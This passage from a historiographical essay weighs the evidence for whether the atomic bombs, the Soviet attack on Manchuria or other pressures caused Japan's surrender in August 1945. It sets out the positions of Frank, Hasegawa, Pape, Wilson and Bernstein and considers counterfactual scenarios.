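Frank therefore puts more weight on what the Emperor said at the time. According to the diary of Lieutenant Colonel Masahiko Takeshita, who was not in the room, the Emperor mentioned the destructive power of the atomic bomb at the imperial conference in the early hours of 10 August. In History News Network's *Response to Critics of My Book*, Hasegawa asks why none of the accounts by men who attended includes the remark. Frank answers that Takeshita was Anami's brother-in-law, saw him constantly that week, and got many other things right, and that Japan's official military history accepts the entry. Takeshita may well have heard the remark from Anami, but it was probably not the centre of the speech, because several people in the room did not record it.

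The defence of the beaches near Tokyo does appear to have been central. Shoji, in *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War*, quotes the Emperor complaining that the positions at Kujukurihama, where he expected a landing, were unfinished, and that the divisions there would not have their equipment until after mid-September. He had begun to doubt the army's assurances weeks before Hiroshima. In early June he sent his own aides to look at the coast. Umezu then told him that the forces in Manchuria had enough ammunition for only one battle, and an admiral the Emperor had sent on an inspection tour described suicide boats with used car engines. On 20 June the Emperor told Togo that Japan was not ready to fight at home and that he wanted the war ended quickly.

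This is evidence for denial, but the bomb cannot have caused a loss of confidence that had already occurred by June. At most, it removed whatever confidence was left.

Frank thinks the Emperor's complaint about the beaches was partly tactical. The Emperor needed the army to obey, so he attacked the plan its morale depended on. If Frank is right, the speech is evidence of what the Emperor thought would persuade generals, and only indirect evidence of his own reasons.

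The same caution applies to the broadcast of 15 August, which cited the enemy's new bomb and left out the Soviet attack. Michael Kort (2006) stresses this speech in *Racing the Enemy*, a review of Hasegawa's book of that title. Of twelve statements by Japanese leaders about why the war ended, Hasegawa had counted two that cited the bomb, three that cited the Soviets and seven that cited both. Kort objects that this count gives an offhand remark Suzuki made to his doctor the same weight as the most important speech of the Emperor's life. He is right that the count proves little. But a speech written to reconcile a nation to defeat is also the most likely place to find a face-saving reason, and two days later the Emperor gave the armed forces a different reason, the Soviet attack.

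A private letter from the Emperor is more useful on this point. Soon after the formal surrender, he wrote to his son, the Crown Prince, that Japan had lost because its military had underestimated the Americans and British and trusted in spirit over science. He did not mention the Soviets. Frank considers this very telling, and nobody has suggested a motive for deceiving a child in a letter that stayed hidden for decades. But the Emperor was explaining why Japan lost the war, which is not quite the same as why it surrendered when it did.

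### Punishment, denial or excuse?

The Emperor's words at the second imperial conference, on 14 August, best fit the view that punishing civilians made Japan surrender. He said that more war would reduce the nation to ashes and that he could not bear to let his people suffer any longer. Hasegawa contrasts this with the Emperor's earlier behaviour. American fire raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima, yet on 30 July the Emperor was most worried about the sacred treasures that symbolised his house. Japan's leaders had already seen sixty cities burn without surrendering, so it is not obvious that pity for the people of one more would have changed their minds.

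Japan's leaders may, however, have feared the survivors. Frank finds that the Emperor's statements from 10 to 17 August repeatedly raised the "domestic situation", meaning the danger that hungry and homeless people would turn on the throne. When Suzuki hesitated over the Byrnes reply, Kido warned him that refusing it would expose tens of millions to air raids and starvation and, more important, might cause unrest. This resembles Douhet's theory, except that there was no revolt. Butow observes that the Japanese public put no pressure on the government to make peace, and Frank thinks that real unrest was slight and the leaders' fears exaggerated. On this account, punishment worked by making the government fear what its people might do. But hunger and fire raids had been adding to that fear since well before August. Frank treats the atomic bombs as one part of the wider campaign, a part that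 may have made an uprising seem closer.

Suzuki's testimony is good evidence for denial. In December 1945 he told American interrogators that the Supreme Council had not believed air attack alone could beat Japan, and so had prepared for a decisive battle at the landing beaches. After the atomic bomb, he said, its members believed the Americans would no longer try to land, and decided to sue for peace. Hasegawa points out that the Japanese word for "atomic bomb" is the same in the singular and the plural, so Suzuki may have meant both bombs. In that case, his testimony does not show that he gave up before the Soviet attack. Hasegawa is right that the testimony doesn't settle the date, but his objection doesn't affect the reason Suzuki gave. Suzuki gave the cabinet a similar reason on 13 August, when he said the bombs had made the traditional defence of the homeland useless.

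Suzuki was wrong, though, about what his military colleagues believed. When Togo asked Umezu on 9 August whether the army could stop a landing, Umezu replied that some of the enemy would get ashore but that he was confident of inflicting severe casualties. The army explained in a September report to the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the bomb would be hard to use on a battlefield where the two sides were close together and the units scattered. The officers were considering whether atomic bombs could break their defences, while Suzuki worried that the Americans would not invade at all. The officers had some grounds for expecting an invasion, since, as Hasegawa notes, American planners never replaced their invasion plan with one that relied on atomic bombs alone.

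In *Downfall*, Frank argued that the senior officers in Tokyo saw Suzuki's point and realised that without an invasion they had no strategy left except national suicide. After reading Hasegawa's book he changed his mind, and he now thinks the Emperor's announcement did more than either the bombs or the Soviets to break the generals' will. His best example is Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff. Kawabe wrote on 7 August that the reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him and that Japan must fight on. On the 9th he still wanted to fight, and he resigned himself to defeat only when Umezu told him what the Emperor had said.

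Writers who argue that the bombs gave Japan's leaders an excuse to surrender usually quote Yonai. On 12 August the Navy Minister told an aide, Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi, that the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack were "in a way a godsend", because the government would not have to say that it was stopping the war over conditions at home. The remark is valuable evidence because Takagi noted it during the crisis. But Yonai named both the bombs and the Soviet attack, so it doesn't show that the bombs mattered more. He also said that neither was his reason for wanting peace. He had wanted it all along because he feared the domestic situation, so his remark shows that the bombs were useful to someone who had already made up his mind.

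Suzuki said after the war that the bomb had provided "an extremely favorable opportunity to commence peace talks", which also supports the theory. But both men already favoured surrender on 9 August, and according to the theory, the bomb gave the *army* a way to yield. The army's leaders did not act as if they wanted one. Officers who wanted to blame defeat on American science would have had reason to announce quickly that the weapon was atomic and irresistible. Instead, they refused for two days to call it atomic, and then argued that the Americans could not have many, that the bombs would be less powerful than people feared, or that world opinion would stop their use. When Anami finally submitted, he cited only the Emperor's personal plea, not the bomb or the Soviets. Obedience to the Emperor allowed a soldier to stop fighting with his honour intact, and the bomb contributed by helping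 to persuade the Emperor to make that plea.

How much the bomb helped end the war is uncertain. The Emperor's aide-de-camp, Shigeru Hasunuma, testified that the bomb made no great impression on him on 8 and 9 August, because too little was yet known about Hiroshima. Asada answers that Togo and Kido knew the Emperor's mind far better, and that the Emperor, as a scientist, understood what such a weapon could do. Frank himself says that the record doesn't definitively show what moved the Emperor. There is a good case that the bomb was one of the main reasons for the surrender, but the surviving testimony is not enough to show that it was *the* reason.

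### What Nagasaki added

If the bombs worked as a threat, the second should have mattered a great deal. Toyoda had doubted that the Americans could have many bombs, and a second explosion was the obvious way to prove him wrong. News of the Nagasaki bombing reached the Supreme Council at about 11:30 on 9 August, while it was arguing over surrender terms.

It is hard to find anyone whom the Nagasaki bomb persuaded. The council split three to three, and the cabinet was still deadlocked that night. Togo and Toyoda did not mention the Nagasaki news in their later accounts of the meeting, and Japan's official military history found no record that treated the bomb's effect as serious. Hasegawa believes the decision would have been the same without it. Even Asada calls it "unnecessary to induce Japan to surrender", though he thinks it probably had a confirming effect by making Suzuki fear that the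 Americans would keep dropping atomic bombs instead of invading. The Nuclear Museum writes in its overview of the debate that, by all accounts, Nagasaki did not change Tokyo's calculations much.

Frank disagrees. He used to think that Nagasaki had worked only indirectly, by weakening the argument that the Americans had no more bombs. He now gives it a larger role because of what Anami said on 9 August. That morning Anami told the Supreme Council that it could not base its plans on the assumption of further atomic attacks. That afternoon he gave the cabinet his warning about a hundred bombs and an attack on Tokyo. Frank also cites Toyoda's recollection that the council began the day "bullish" about fighting on, despite Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, and turned to discussing terms only later.

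Neither point is conclusive. Suzuki had called the council to discuss ending the war, so it would have reached the question of terms anyway. Anami's figure came from the tortured American pilot, not from Nagasaki, although a second bomb must have made it easier to believe. Anami also did not draw the conclusion that Frank's argument would suggest. After telling his colleagues that the capital might be destroyed, he kept demanding four conditions for another five days or so, first against the Potsdam terms and then, in effect, against the Byrnes reply.

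Frank answers that Anami damaged his own case, whether he meant to or not, because crediting the enemy with a hundred atomic bombs made fighting on sound hopeless. The Emperor's opinion was the one that mattered, and after talking with Kido from 16:35 to 17:20 that afternoon, he favoured a single condition. Both men could have known about Nagasaki by then, and possibly about Anami's claim, but historians do not know what they discussed.

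## How strong is the case that the Soviet attack ended the war?

Kido went to the Emperor on the afternoon of 9 August, straight after Shigemitsu visited him. Shigemitsu recalled in his memoirs that he had warned Kido that further Soviet advances would be bad for the imperial house. If he remembered correctly, one of the last arguments Kido heard before the Emperor settled on a single condition was about the Soviet Union. Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) uses evidence of this kind to argue that the Soviet attack did more than the atomic bombs to make Japan surrender.

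Others had argued this before Hasegawa. The Japan Times' *Soviet checkmate finished Japan* (2005) credits the journalist Murray Sayle with making the case in the New Yorker ten years earlier, and Asada says left-wing historians in Japan had long believed it. Hasegawa, who reads Russian as well as Japanese, supported it with much more archival evidence. In a roundtable on Hasegawa's book held by H-Diplo, an online network of diplomatic historians, Frank wrote the most detailed criticism of its account of events in Tokyo. He also called it the first work with a real claim to have surpassed Butow's.

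Hasegawa's claim is more limited than people often suggest. In his 2007 article, he says that neither the bombs nor the Soviet attack was "a knock-out punch". He thinks the immediate cause of the surrender was the Emperor's decision, which a small group of officials arranged. In his view, the Soviet attack gave these officials a stronger motive than the bombs did. The attack ended their hope of a mediated peace, gave the army a second major enemy, and raised the prospect that Stalin would help decide the throne's future.

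He has since stressed how uncertain the ranking is. In an interview with Yamaguchi, Yoshida and Compel, *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2019), he said there is "no smoking gun" for either side and that everything written on the question is speculation. Historians lack the papers the government burned, the Imperial Household Agency's records, which are still closed, and Anami's unpublished diary. He still thinks the circumstantial evidence favours the Soviet attack.

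### The attack on Manchuria

The Soviet Union had gathered about 1.6 million men in the Far East, with more than 5,000 each of combat aircraft and armoured vehicles. Japan's Kwantung Army, which faced them in Manchuria, was large but weak, because the high command had been moving its troops, equipment and ammunition to the home islands since late 1944. According to Frank, Japanese staff officers put its fighting power at six and two-thirds divisions. Its plan of 5 July was to give up most of Manchuria and hold a small triangle along the Korean border, but nobody told the units guarding the frontier.

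In Moscow, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov handed Ambassador Sato a declaration of war that took effect at midnight. Sato assumed this meant midnight in Moscow, but it meant midnight on the Manchurian front, less than an hour away. Hasegawa writes that Sato's cable warning Tokyo never left Moscow, probably because the Soviet government had told the telegraph office to hold it. The Japanese government learned of the attack only from a news agency.

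Soviet armies invaded from several directions at once. In the west, a tank army crossed the Greater Khingan mountains, where Japanese planners had not expected a large armoured force. By 12 August it had advanced more than 300 kilometres and was running short of fuel.

Japan's leaders knew hardly any of this when the Supreme Council met on 9 August, since the first reports included only a fraction of the attacking divisions and omitted the western thrust. Frank argued in *Downfall* that the Emperor had decided to surrender before an accurate account arrived. Hasegawa replies that the military situation in Manchuria mattered little, because Soviet entry into the war was enough to end the hope of mediation. This is a good answer on the diplomacy, but it also means that the speed of the Soviet advance, which popular accounts often emphasise, can't explain much of what happened in Tokyo that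 day.

### Losing the mediator

When Molotov finally agreed to see Sato on 8 August, everyone on the Japanese side expected him to answer about Prince Konoe's mission. The journalist who telephoned the news of the attack remembered that Togo kept asking whether he was sure. Sakomizu, the cabinet secretary, wrote that he felt as if the ground under him were collapsing.

Togo could put off a decision on the Potsdam terms as long as Moscow might still get Japan better ones. The Soviet attack ended that possibility, so he had no reason to wait. Frank agrees that the attack mattered more to Togo and his allies than the atomic bombs did, even though he considers the bombs the most important cause of the surrender overall.

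Hasegawa and Frank disagree about how much this group's hopes mattered. Hasegawa calls Soviet mediation Japan's "last hope". Frank answers that it was the last hope of Togo and Konoe, while the generals, who had more power, had put their hopes in Ketsu-go. He adds that the government approached Moscow very slowly for one with no other hope. Its first contacts were not meant to reveal that Japan wanted a mediator, and the Supreme Council never agreed on terms to offer.

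Frank is right about the generals, but the Emperor broke the deadlock, and he had backed the Konoe mission. Hasegawa detects some resentment at having relied on Moscow in the account of the war that the Emperor dictated afterwards. Losing Moscow as a mediator could therefore have affected the Emperor, who mattered most, even if it didn't move Umezu and Anami.

The Soviet attack did not immediately produce terms the Allies would accept. News of it pushed the Emperor to tell the government to settle the question of ending the war, which Frank counts as an important step. But the four conditions the army's side wanted that morning were the most favourable set that officials had drafted for Konoe before Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. Hasegawa himself told his interviewers that one could cite the split in the Supreme Council to argue that the Soviet attack was not decisive either.

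### Could Ketsu-go survive a second front?

Hasegawa also argues that the army's plan depended on Soviet neutrality. The staff records he cites make it hard to accept Asada's claim that the bomb was the greater shock because the army expected a Soviet attack sooner or later. In early July the General Staff judged that a large attack was unlikely before February 1946, though it advised watching closely in August and September. At the end of July, an intelligence officer warned that the Soviets might attack as early as 10 August. Colonel Suetaka Tanemura, who wanted to keep them neutral, objected that Stalin was "not so stupid" as to attack so soon, and his view prevailed. On 8 August army planners were still studying what to do if Moscow demanded that Japan leave the Asian mainland. They preferred to agree, and hoped that the Soviets would then stay neutral or even join the war on Japan's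 side.

The attack did shock the army, but it is much less clear that the shock made the army want to surrender. The planners had also drafted a policy in case the Soviets attacked. Japan would fight them only in self-defence, avoid declaring war, keep negotiating and impose martial law. On the 9th, Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, made a similar proposal to abandon Manchuria, defend Korea and replace the cabinet with a military dictatorship so that the war against the United States could go on. At the imperial conference that night, Umezu said that Ketsu-go could still work.

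Frank thinks Umezu's position was reasonable, because the Soviets had very few ships that could land an army. They could put small forces of light infantry ashore, but few tanks or guns. When they landed on Shimushu, in the Kuril Islands north of Japan, on 18 August, the small Japanese garrison came close to destroying the landing force. The Soviet army could take Manchuria and probably Korea, but it could not reach the beaches where Umezu expected to fight the Americans.

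Hasegawa finds Kawabe's diary entry on Hiroshima matter-of-fact, whereas the entry for 9 August begins, "The Soviets have finally risen!" He thinks the exclamation mark shows that the Soviet attack shocked Kawabe more. That is weak evidence, and both entries end with the same resolve to fight on. In 1949 Kawabe told American interrogators that Hiroshima's destruction had become known only gradually, whereas the Soviet attack was a great and immediate shock. But when they asked which had done more to end the war, he said he could not give a definite answer.

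Admiral Toyoda said in 1949 that the Soviet attack had done more than the atomic bombs to hasten the surrender, because it made any reasonable plan of operations impossible. Major-General Masakazu Amano, the head of army operations, said headquarters had no definite plan for holding off the Soviets for any length of time while fighting a decisive battle with the Americans. Lieutenant-General Sumihisa Ikeda, who had served in the Kwantung Army and knew its condition, remembered feeling when the Soviets attacked that Japan's chances were gone.

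Frank doubts Toyoda's and Kawabe's statements because they made them years later. Hasegawa asks what they stood to gain by crediting the Soviets, especially when their interrogators were Americans who, he thinks, would rather have heard about the bomb. He also cites one early document, from November 1945, in which the Army Ministry told the occupation authorities that the Soviet attack had "the most direct impact" on the decision to surrender. But two months earlier, in the report prepared for the Diet, the army had said that the attack did not directly affect its confidence in winning the battle for the homeland, though it admitted that it had not expected to fight on two fronts. Because the army gave two different answers within a few months, neither deserves much weight.

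The officers' actions in August are better evidence than their testimony. Toyoda testified that once the Soviets had attacked, it was time to accept the Potsdam terms. Yet he sided with Anami and Umezu at both imperial conferences, giving no sign that the Soviet attack had convinced him the war was hopeless.

### The fear of a Soviet occupation

The most original part of Hasegawa's argument is that the Emperor's circle, hoping to save the throne, concluded that Japan should surrender to the Americans quickly, before Stalin had conquered enough to dictate terms. Before 9 August, Japan's leaders saw the Soviet Union as a possible friend and the United States as the enemy that demanded unconditional surrender. The Soviet attack reversed this, because the Potsdam Declaration had at least left the Emperor's future open, while nobody could expect a communist government to protect a monarchy. The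 Byrnes reply, which left Japan's form of government to its people, looked more attractive for the same reason.

The clearest evidence is a remark by Prime Minister Suzuki on 13 August, after Anami had asked him to postpone the decision. Suzuki said that if Japan delayed, the Soviets would take Manchuria, Korea, southern Sakhalin and also Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. He said, "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States." This fits Hasegawa's theory almost perfectly, but the source is somewhat weak. The remark comes from Hando's popular history, which gives no reference for it, so historians can't be sure Suzuki said it. It seems to be the one Kort dismisses as an offhand comment to a navy doctor, though Suzuki may well have meant it.

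The danger to Hokkaido was real. The Japanese commander there had 114,000 troops to cover a very large island and had prepared nothing at Rumoi, where the Soviets meant to land. In *Downfall*, Frank judged that the Soviet navy could have carried three divisions across in stages, and that their chances appeared very good. This is somewhat at odds with what he later wrote about Soviet shipping, though a landing on an undefended coast is easier than one on a fortified island like Shimushu. Stalin could also make demands without landing. Hasegawa says that Stalin, in his negotiations with Truman, asked for an occupation zone in part of Hokkaido and a slice of Tokyo.

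Hasegawa has much less evidence about the Emperor. He admits that it is difficult to document how the Soviet attack influenced the Emperor, and offers the fear of Soviet interference as a conjecture. The Soviet Union almost disappears from the leaders' recorded discussions after 9 August. Hasegawa explains this as denial by leaders who had made a humiliating mistake in trusting Moscow and did not want to draw attention to it. He may be right, but a theory is very hard to test if silence counts as evidence for it. He also does not allow his opponents the same argument about the bomb. The men at the imperial conference did not record the Emperor mentioning the bomb, and Hasegawa took this as a reason to doubt that he had.

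One document issued in the Emperor's name does support him. The rescript of 17 August told soldiers and sailors that continuing the war now that the Soviets had joined it would endanger "the very foundation of the empire's existence", and it did not mention the atomic bomb. Frank points out that the commanders in China and Southeast Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese soldiers, were then refusing to surrender. For officers on the Asian mainland, a Soviet invasion was a far more persuasive reason to stop than a bomb dropped on Japan. Frank therefore thinks the Soviet attack played an important part in getting the armies overseas to obey the decision to surrender, but not in the decision itself.

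The other official statements do not settle the matter. When the Emperor met his most senior officers on 14 August, he cited both the Soviet attack and the enemy's scientific power. In his radio address on the 15th, Suzuki said that the Soviet attack had prompted the cabinet's final decision and that further atomic bombs would destroy the basis of the nation. Konoe's first reaction on 9 August was that the Soviet attack might be "a god-sent gift" for controlling the army, so it could evidently serve as an excuse, just as the bomb could.

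Two of the motives Frank stresses, fear of domestic revolt and loss of confidence in Ketsu-go, did not depend on the Soviets, and the Emperor had both before August. Hasegawa agrees about the fear of revolt and thinks a communist power at the border made it worse. Separating these fears would probably require records that are still closed.

Much of Kort's review disputes a different claim in the book, that Truman hurried to use the bomb to end the war before Stalin could join it. Kort cites a letter of 18 July in which Truman told his wife, with evident pleasure, that Stalin would go to war on 15 August. The dispute matters for judging Truman but has little bearing on why Tokyo surrendered. On that question, Kort mainly objects that Hasegawa passes over the testimony about the bomb collected by Asada, Frank and the historian Robert Newman. This is a fairer criticism of the book than of the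 2007 article, which goes through much of the testimony item by item.

### Pape's argument from military weakness

Pape reached a similar conclusion with a different argument twelve years before *Racing the Enemy*. *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993), an article he later adapted for *Bombing to Win*, argues that Japan gave in because its leaders saw that they could no longer defend the home islands. He thought they would have surrendered at about the same time without the fire raids or the atomic bombs.

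Pape credits three kinds of military pressure. The naval blockade cut off the fuel and raw materials that Japan needed to equip and train the army for Ketsu-go. The capture of Okinawa gave the Americans a base from which to invade. The Soviet attack broke the Kwantung Army, which Pape says people regarded as Japan's best force. If that army collapsed so quickly, the less well-trained divisions at home could not expect to stop the Americans. Pape also relies on timing. Civilians had been badly exposed to bombing since March, but the leaders' positions shifted later, as the military outlook worsened.

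The argument about the blockade and the beaches fits the Emperor's complaints about the coastal defences, and his doubts about the army date from about the time Okinawa fell. But the blockade also made civilians hungry, which was why the court feared unrest, so it is not a pure case of denial. The same shortage of shipping could stop a factory making rifles and empty a city's rice stores.

Pape's account of the Kwantung Army is less convincing. Tokyo did not know on 9 August how badly the army was doing, so its collapse can hardly explain the Emperor's decision that night, although it might have added to the pressure by the 14th. The leaders also would not have learned much about their best troops from the collapse, because those troops had already left, and Umezu had warned the Emperor in June how weak the rest were.

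Pape and Hasegawa also differ in a way that is easy to miss when writers cite them together. Pape thinks Japan's leaders recognised that their military strategy had failed. Hasegawa calls the surrender "above all a political decision, not a military one", and could accept that Umezu still believed in Ketsu-go. Umezu's statement at the imperial conference is therefore a bigger problem for Pape, whose argument requires that the military leaders, and not only the Emperor and Suzuki, had lost confidence in the plan.

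### Ward Wilson on Hiroshima

In *The Bomb Didn't Beat Japan … Stalin Did* (2013), Ward Wilson, an independent writer on nuclear weapons, compares Hiroshima with the rest of the 68 Japanese cities that the Americans attacked in the summer of 1945. By his count, Hiroshima ranked second in civilian deaths, fourth in the area destroyed and seventeenth in the share of the city destroyed. Japan's leaders had lost a city every other day or so for months without surrendering, and Wilson thinks they saw Hiroshima as another such loss.

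Wilson then compares how each event affected Japan's two plans. After Hiroshima, the government could still ask Stalin to mediate, and the army could still prepare for a decisive battle. Wilson argues that neither plan made sense once the Soviets attacked. He is right about mediation, but his claim about the decisive battle is doubtful because the Soviets lacked the ships to interfere with it.

The ranking by damage is a strong argument against the idea that Japan's leaders surrendered out of pity for bombed civilians, but it leaves out what was new about the weapon. Hasegawa agrees that the bomb was not decisive, but he still sees a qualitative difference between destroying a city with one bomb and burning Tokyo with 279 bombers. Suzuki inferred that the Americans no longer needed to land, and that inference did not depend on whether Hiroshima had suffered more than Toyama or Fukui.

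Wilson's figures also come from surveys made after the war. On 8 August the leaders in Tokyo had only partial reports from Hiroshima, so they could not have confidently ranked its damage against that of other bombed cities. But they had Truman's announcement that more atomic bombs would follow. If the bomb worked as a threat, its effect depended on what they believed about further bombs.

### What kind of coercion would this be?

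If Hasegawa and Pape are broadly right, Japan surrendered because of denial and diplomatic isolation, and its surrender gives little support to the idea that punishing civilians works. The leaders wanted to keep the throne and as much of the old order as they could. They had two ways to get better terms, a bloody battle on the beaches and a deal through Moscow. By mid-August the Soviet attack had ruled out the deal, and the battle looked much less promising to the Emperor.

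Pape's formula can show why a government might keep resisting after losing one of two ways to win better terms. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that the benefit of resisting is 100 and the expected cost is 27. If battle has a 30 per cent chance of winning better terms and mediation independently has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44 per cent, so R is 17. Without mediation, R falls to 3 and the government still resists. If the chance of success in battle then drops to 20 per cent, R falls to −7 and the government surrenders. On these numbers, the Soviet attack could have been necessary for the surrender without being sufficient, which would fit the deadlock on 9 August.

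The fear of a Soviet occupation worked more like the threats Schelling described than like denial, because Japan's leaders could still save the monarchy by surrendering soon, and they valued it far more than their cities. The Soviet threat also made the vague American assurance from Byrnes more valuable, since rejecting it meant risking a Soviet occupation.

But Stalin wanted to take the territory his allies had promised him at Yalta, not to coerce Japan into a quick surrender, and he needed the war to last until he could take it. Hasegawa thinks the news of Hiroshima shocked Stalin because Japan might surrender too early. When Sato asked to see Molotov on 7 August, Stalin learned that Tokyo was still waiting for mediation, and he moved the attack forward by 48 hours. Even Kort finds this part of Hasegawa's book convincing. In Schelling's terms, the Soviet Union used brute force to take land,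 and the United States gained some of the coercive benefit. An attacker without allies or rivals would find this hard to reproduce, because it depended on Japan's leaders being able to choose which enemy to surrender to.

Civilian suffering plays some part even in Hasegawa's account. He thinks the leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions more lives to preserve the kokutai, but he also writes that the devastation made the men around the Emperor fear a revolt against the throne.

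## Can the effects of the bombs and the Soviet attack be separated?

To separate the two causes, historians would ideally study a period in which Japan's leaders had experienced only one of them. The period with only the bomb was very short. On the evening of 8 August, Suzuki received confirmation that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic, and Tokyo learned of the Soviet attack before dawn the next day. There was no period with only the Soviet attack, because Hiroshima had already been bombed and the news from Nagasaki arrived within hours.

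The leaders also feared different things, so an event that changed one man's mind might have had little effect on another's.

Historians rely heavily on what the survivors said later, often to American questioners, because so many records were burned, and the same man could give different answers. Kido testified that the atomic bomb alone could have ended the war and that the Soviet attack only made this easier. In a 1967 interview with Japan's Diet Library, he called both of them crucial. Sakomizu told Allied interrogators that the war could have ended in a similar way without the Soviet attack, but Hasegawa points out that Sakomizu's memoirs describe his shock and fury at the news of it. Anami was dead, so the interrogators asked his secretary, Colonel Saburo Hayashi, what had influenced him. Hayashi didn't mention the bomb, but he was confident that the Soviet attack had made Anami feel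 a greater need to end the war soon. If Hayashi was right, Anami didn't show it, and he argued against accepting the Allied terms until 14 August.

Edward Fuller, in a 2023 article, set aside the testimony and looked at Japan's material position instead. He argued that economic facts could show the bombing to be unnecessary and that officials' statements could not. The historian Barton Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, replied that shortages can show that a country is losing, but its leaders still have to decide to surrender. They may delay for reasons that make sense to them, such as avoiding loss of power, disgrace or punishment. In the extended version of Pape's formula, S stands for these losses, which production figures cannot measure.

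### The two rescripts

Emperor Hirohito gave different audiences different reasons for surrendering. In the *Imperial Rescript on the Termination of the War* (Hirohito, 1945), he told the nation on 15 August that fighting on against "a new and most cruel bomb" would obliterate the Japanese nation and even end human civilisation. His rescript to the armed forces two days later cited the Soviet attack instead.

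The Emperor singled out only the bomb in the first rescript, but his wording leaves open the possibility that the Soviet attack also influenced the surrender. He named the Soviet Union among the four governments whose terms Japan was accepting, and he said that "the general trends of the world" had turned against Japan.

Neither text is a reliable guide to what Hirohito privately thought. In the broadcast he claimed that Japan had gone to war without any thought of infringing other nations' sovereignty or gaining territory, which was plainly untrue. He assured the forces that their fighting spirit was as high as ever. The broadcast was also a government document, which Sakomizu drafted, the cabinet revised and Suzuki signed. Hasegawa told Yamaguchi and colleagues that the government avoided the Japanese word for surrender and spoke only of terminating the war.

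Each audience got the argument most likely to persuade it. A terrible new bomb explained the defeat to civilians without calling anyone's courage into question, while the armies on the Asian mainland had more reason to fear the Soviets. Those armies might also have ignored an ordinary command. The Emperor had already ordered his forces to stop fighting, and the Evening Star's *Rescript Issued* (1945) included an Associated Press explanation that a rescript had more weight than an order.

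A public justification is good evidence of what a government expects its audience to accept, but much weaker evidence of its motives, especially when the reason changes with the audience. The cabinet's statement after the broadcast cited both the bomb and the Soviet attack, so even that week's official explanations do not favour one cause over the other.

The rescripts do agree about the kokutai, the structure of the imperial state. The Emperor said in the first that Japan had been able to preserve it, and in the second that he was making peace in order to maintain it. Japan's leaders had argued mainly about this in private between 9 and 14 August, so on this point the public statements match the records of their meetings. The rescripts are therefore better evidence of what the leaders wanted to save than of which event made them think they might lose it.

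### If neither had happened

Another approach is to ask whether Japan would have surrendered by 1 November 1945, the planned date of the American landing on Kyushu, without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack, or both. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) judged that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by the end of the year, and "in all probability" by 1 November, even if neither had happened and no invasion had been planned.

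This became a foundation for later criticism of Truman. According to FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), critics usually claim that Japan's position was hopeless, that its leaders knew this and were trying to surrender, and that the Americans knew it too from intercepted messages. Even if the first claim is right, the second does not follow. The Supreme Council approved fighting to the end in June, when Japan's position was already desperate.

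The Survey said it based its opinion on a detailed investigation and the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders. Bernstein had examined that evidence in an earlier critique and concluded that it did not support the opinion. He called the Survey "an unreliable guide" to when the war would have ended without the bomb or the Soviets. Hasegawa agrees, and adds that the Survey's evidence overwhelmingly points to the influence of both the bomb and the Soviet attack. Suzuki, for example, testified in December 1945 that the Supreme Council stuck to its plan for a decisive battle until the atomic bomb fell. If so, it is hard to see why it would have given up that plan by November without the bomb.

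Fuel shortages might have forced the army to give in, but probably not by then. Bernstein calculated from the Survey's figures that Japan would still have had about 700,000 barrels of oil in early November, plus about 608,000 barrels of aviation fuel. Ten thousand kamikaze flights would have needed at most 50,000 barrels. The Survey's analysts estimated that half that many flights could sink about 80 ships and damage about 900. The fuel figures are shaky, since the Survey's investigators could locate only 316,000 barrels of the aviation fuel. Much of that was in caves, and American attacks on railways might have kept it from reaching the airfields. Still, the figures weaken Pape's argument that the blockade had deprived Ketsu-go of fuel, at least for the suicide aircraft.

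Several senior American officers said after the war that the bomb had been unnecessary, and writers often quote them in support of the Survey. But none of these officers was well placed to know what the Emperor would do, and Bernstein found no good evidence that, before Hiroshima, Admirals Leahy, King, Nimitz and Halsey, or Generals Arnold, LeMay and Eisenhower, had opposed using the bomb. All except Eisenhower had an interest in showing that their own service would have won the war anyway, by blockade or by conventional bombing.

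If the Survey was right, however, Japan would be a much better example of successful punishment than it is on most other accounts. With no atomic bombs, no Soviet attack and no threat of invasion, the pressure would have come mainly from fire raids and hunger. Bernstein argues that letting in enough food to prevent mass starvation, as Fuller suggested, would have eased the leaders' fear of unrest and so removed some of the pressure to surrender. The planned attacks on the railways would have made hunger far worse by the winter, so a surrender in those months is quite possible, but the Survey was wrong to treat it as nearly certain.

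Waiting would also have led to more deaths. Bernstein cites an estimate by Robert Newman that about 100,000 people were dying each week, many of them civilians in the Asian countries where the war continued. At that rate, about 1.1 million more people would have died if the war had ended on 31 October instead of 15 August.

### If only the bombs had fallen

Hasegawa thinks the two bombs alone would probably not have made Japan surrender, because the government would have gone on waiting for Moscow to answer. The Americans could have dropped a third bomb in the second half of August and a fourth in early September, and expected to have seven in all before November. He says he doesn't know how many bombs it would have taken. More bombs might have worn down the Japanese or hardened them, or even made them prefer a Soviet occupation to an American one.

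Those who think the bomb mattered most can respond by citing the Emperor's remark to Togo on 8 August. They can also cite Kido's and Sakomizu's testimony, though it is weaker evidence.

Hasegawa's argument depends on what Stalin would have done instead of attacking. If Stalin had kept Tokyo waiting, Togo might have waited too. But Stalin could also have stayed neutral and refused to receive Prince Konoe. Togo would then have had no reason to delay, even without a Soviet attack, and the peace party would have had to choose between the Potsdam terms and Ketsu-go. So Hasegawa has a good case that Japan's leaders had to lose hope of mediation before they would surrender, but a weaker case that only a Soviet attack could have made them lose it.

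The Americans might also have changed how they used the bombs. After Nagasaki, LeMay pressed for a third atomic attack and Nimitz was eager to recommend more. But General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, seriously considered using atomic bombs against Japanese troops during the landing on Kyushu, which would probably have required holding some bombs back until November. If the Americans had done this, they would have moved from punishing cities to destroying the Japanese army's defences, and a surrender would have been at least partly a success for denial.

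### If only the Soviets had attacked

Bernstein considered it "far more likely than not" that the Soviet attack would have brought surrender before November without the atomic bomb. Hasegawa thinks it almost certain. Asada, who considers the bomb the most important cause of surrender, says only that Japan might not have surrendered by then without it. That is compatible with Bernstein's estimate, so they disagree less than they seem to.

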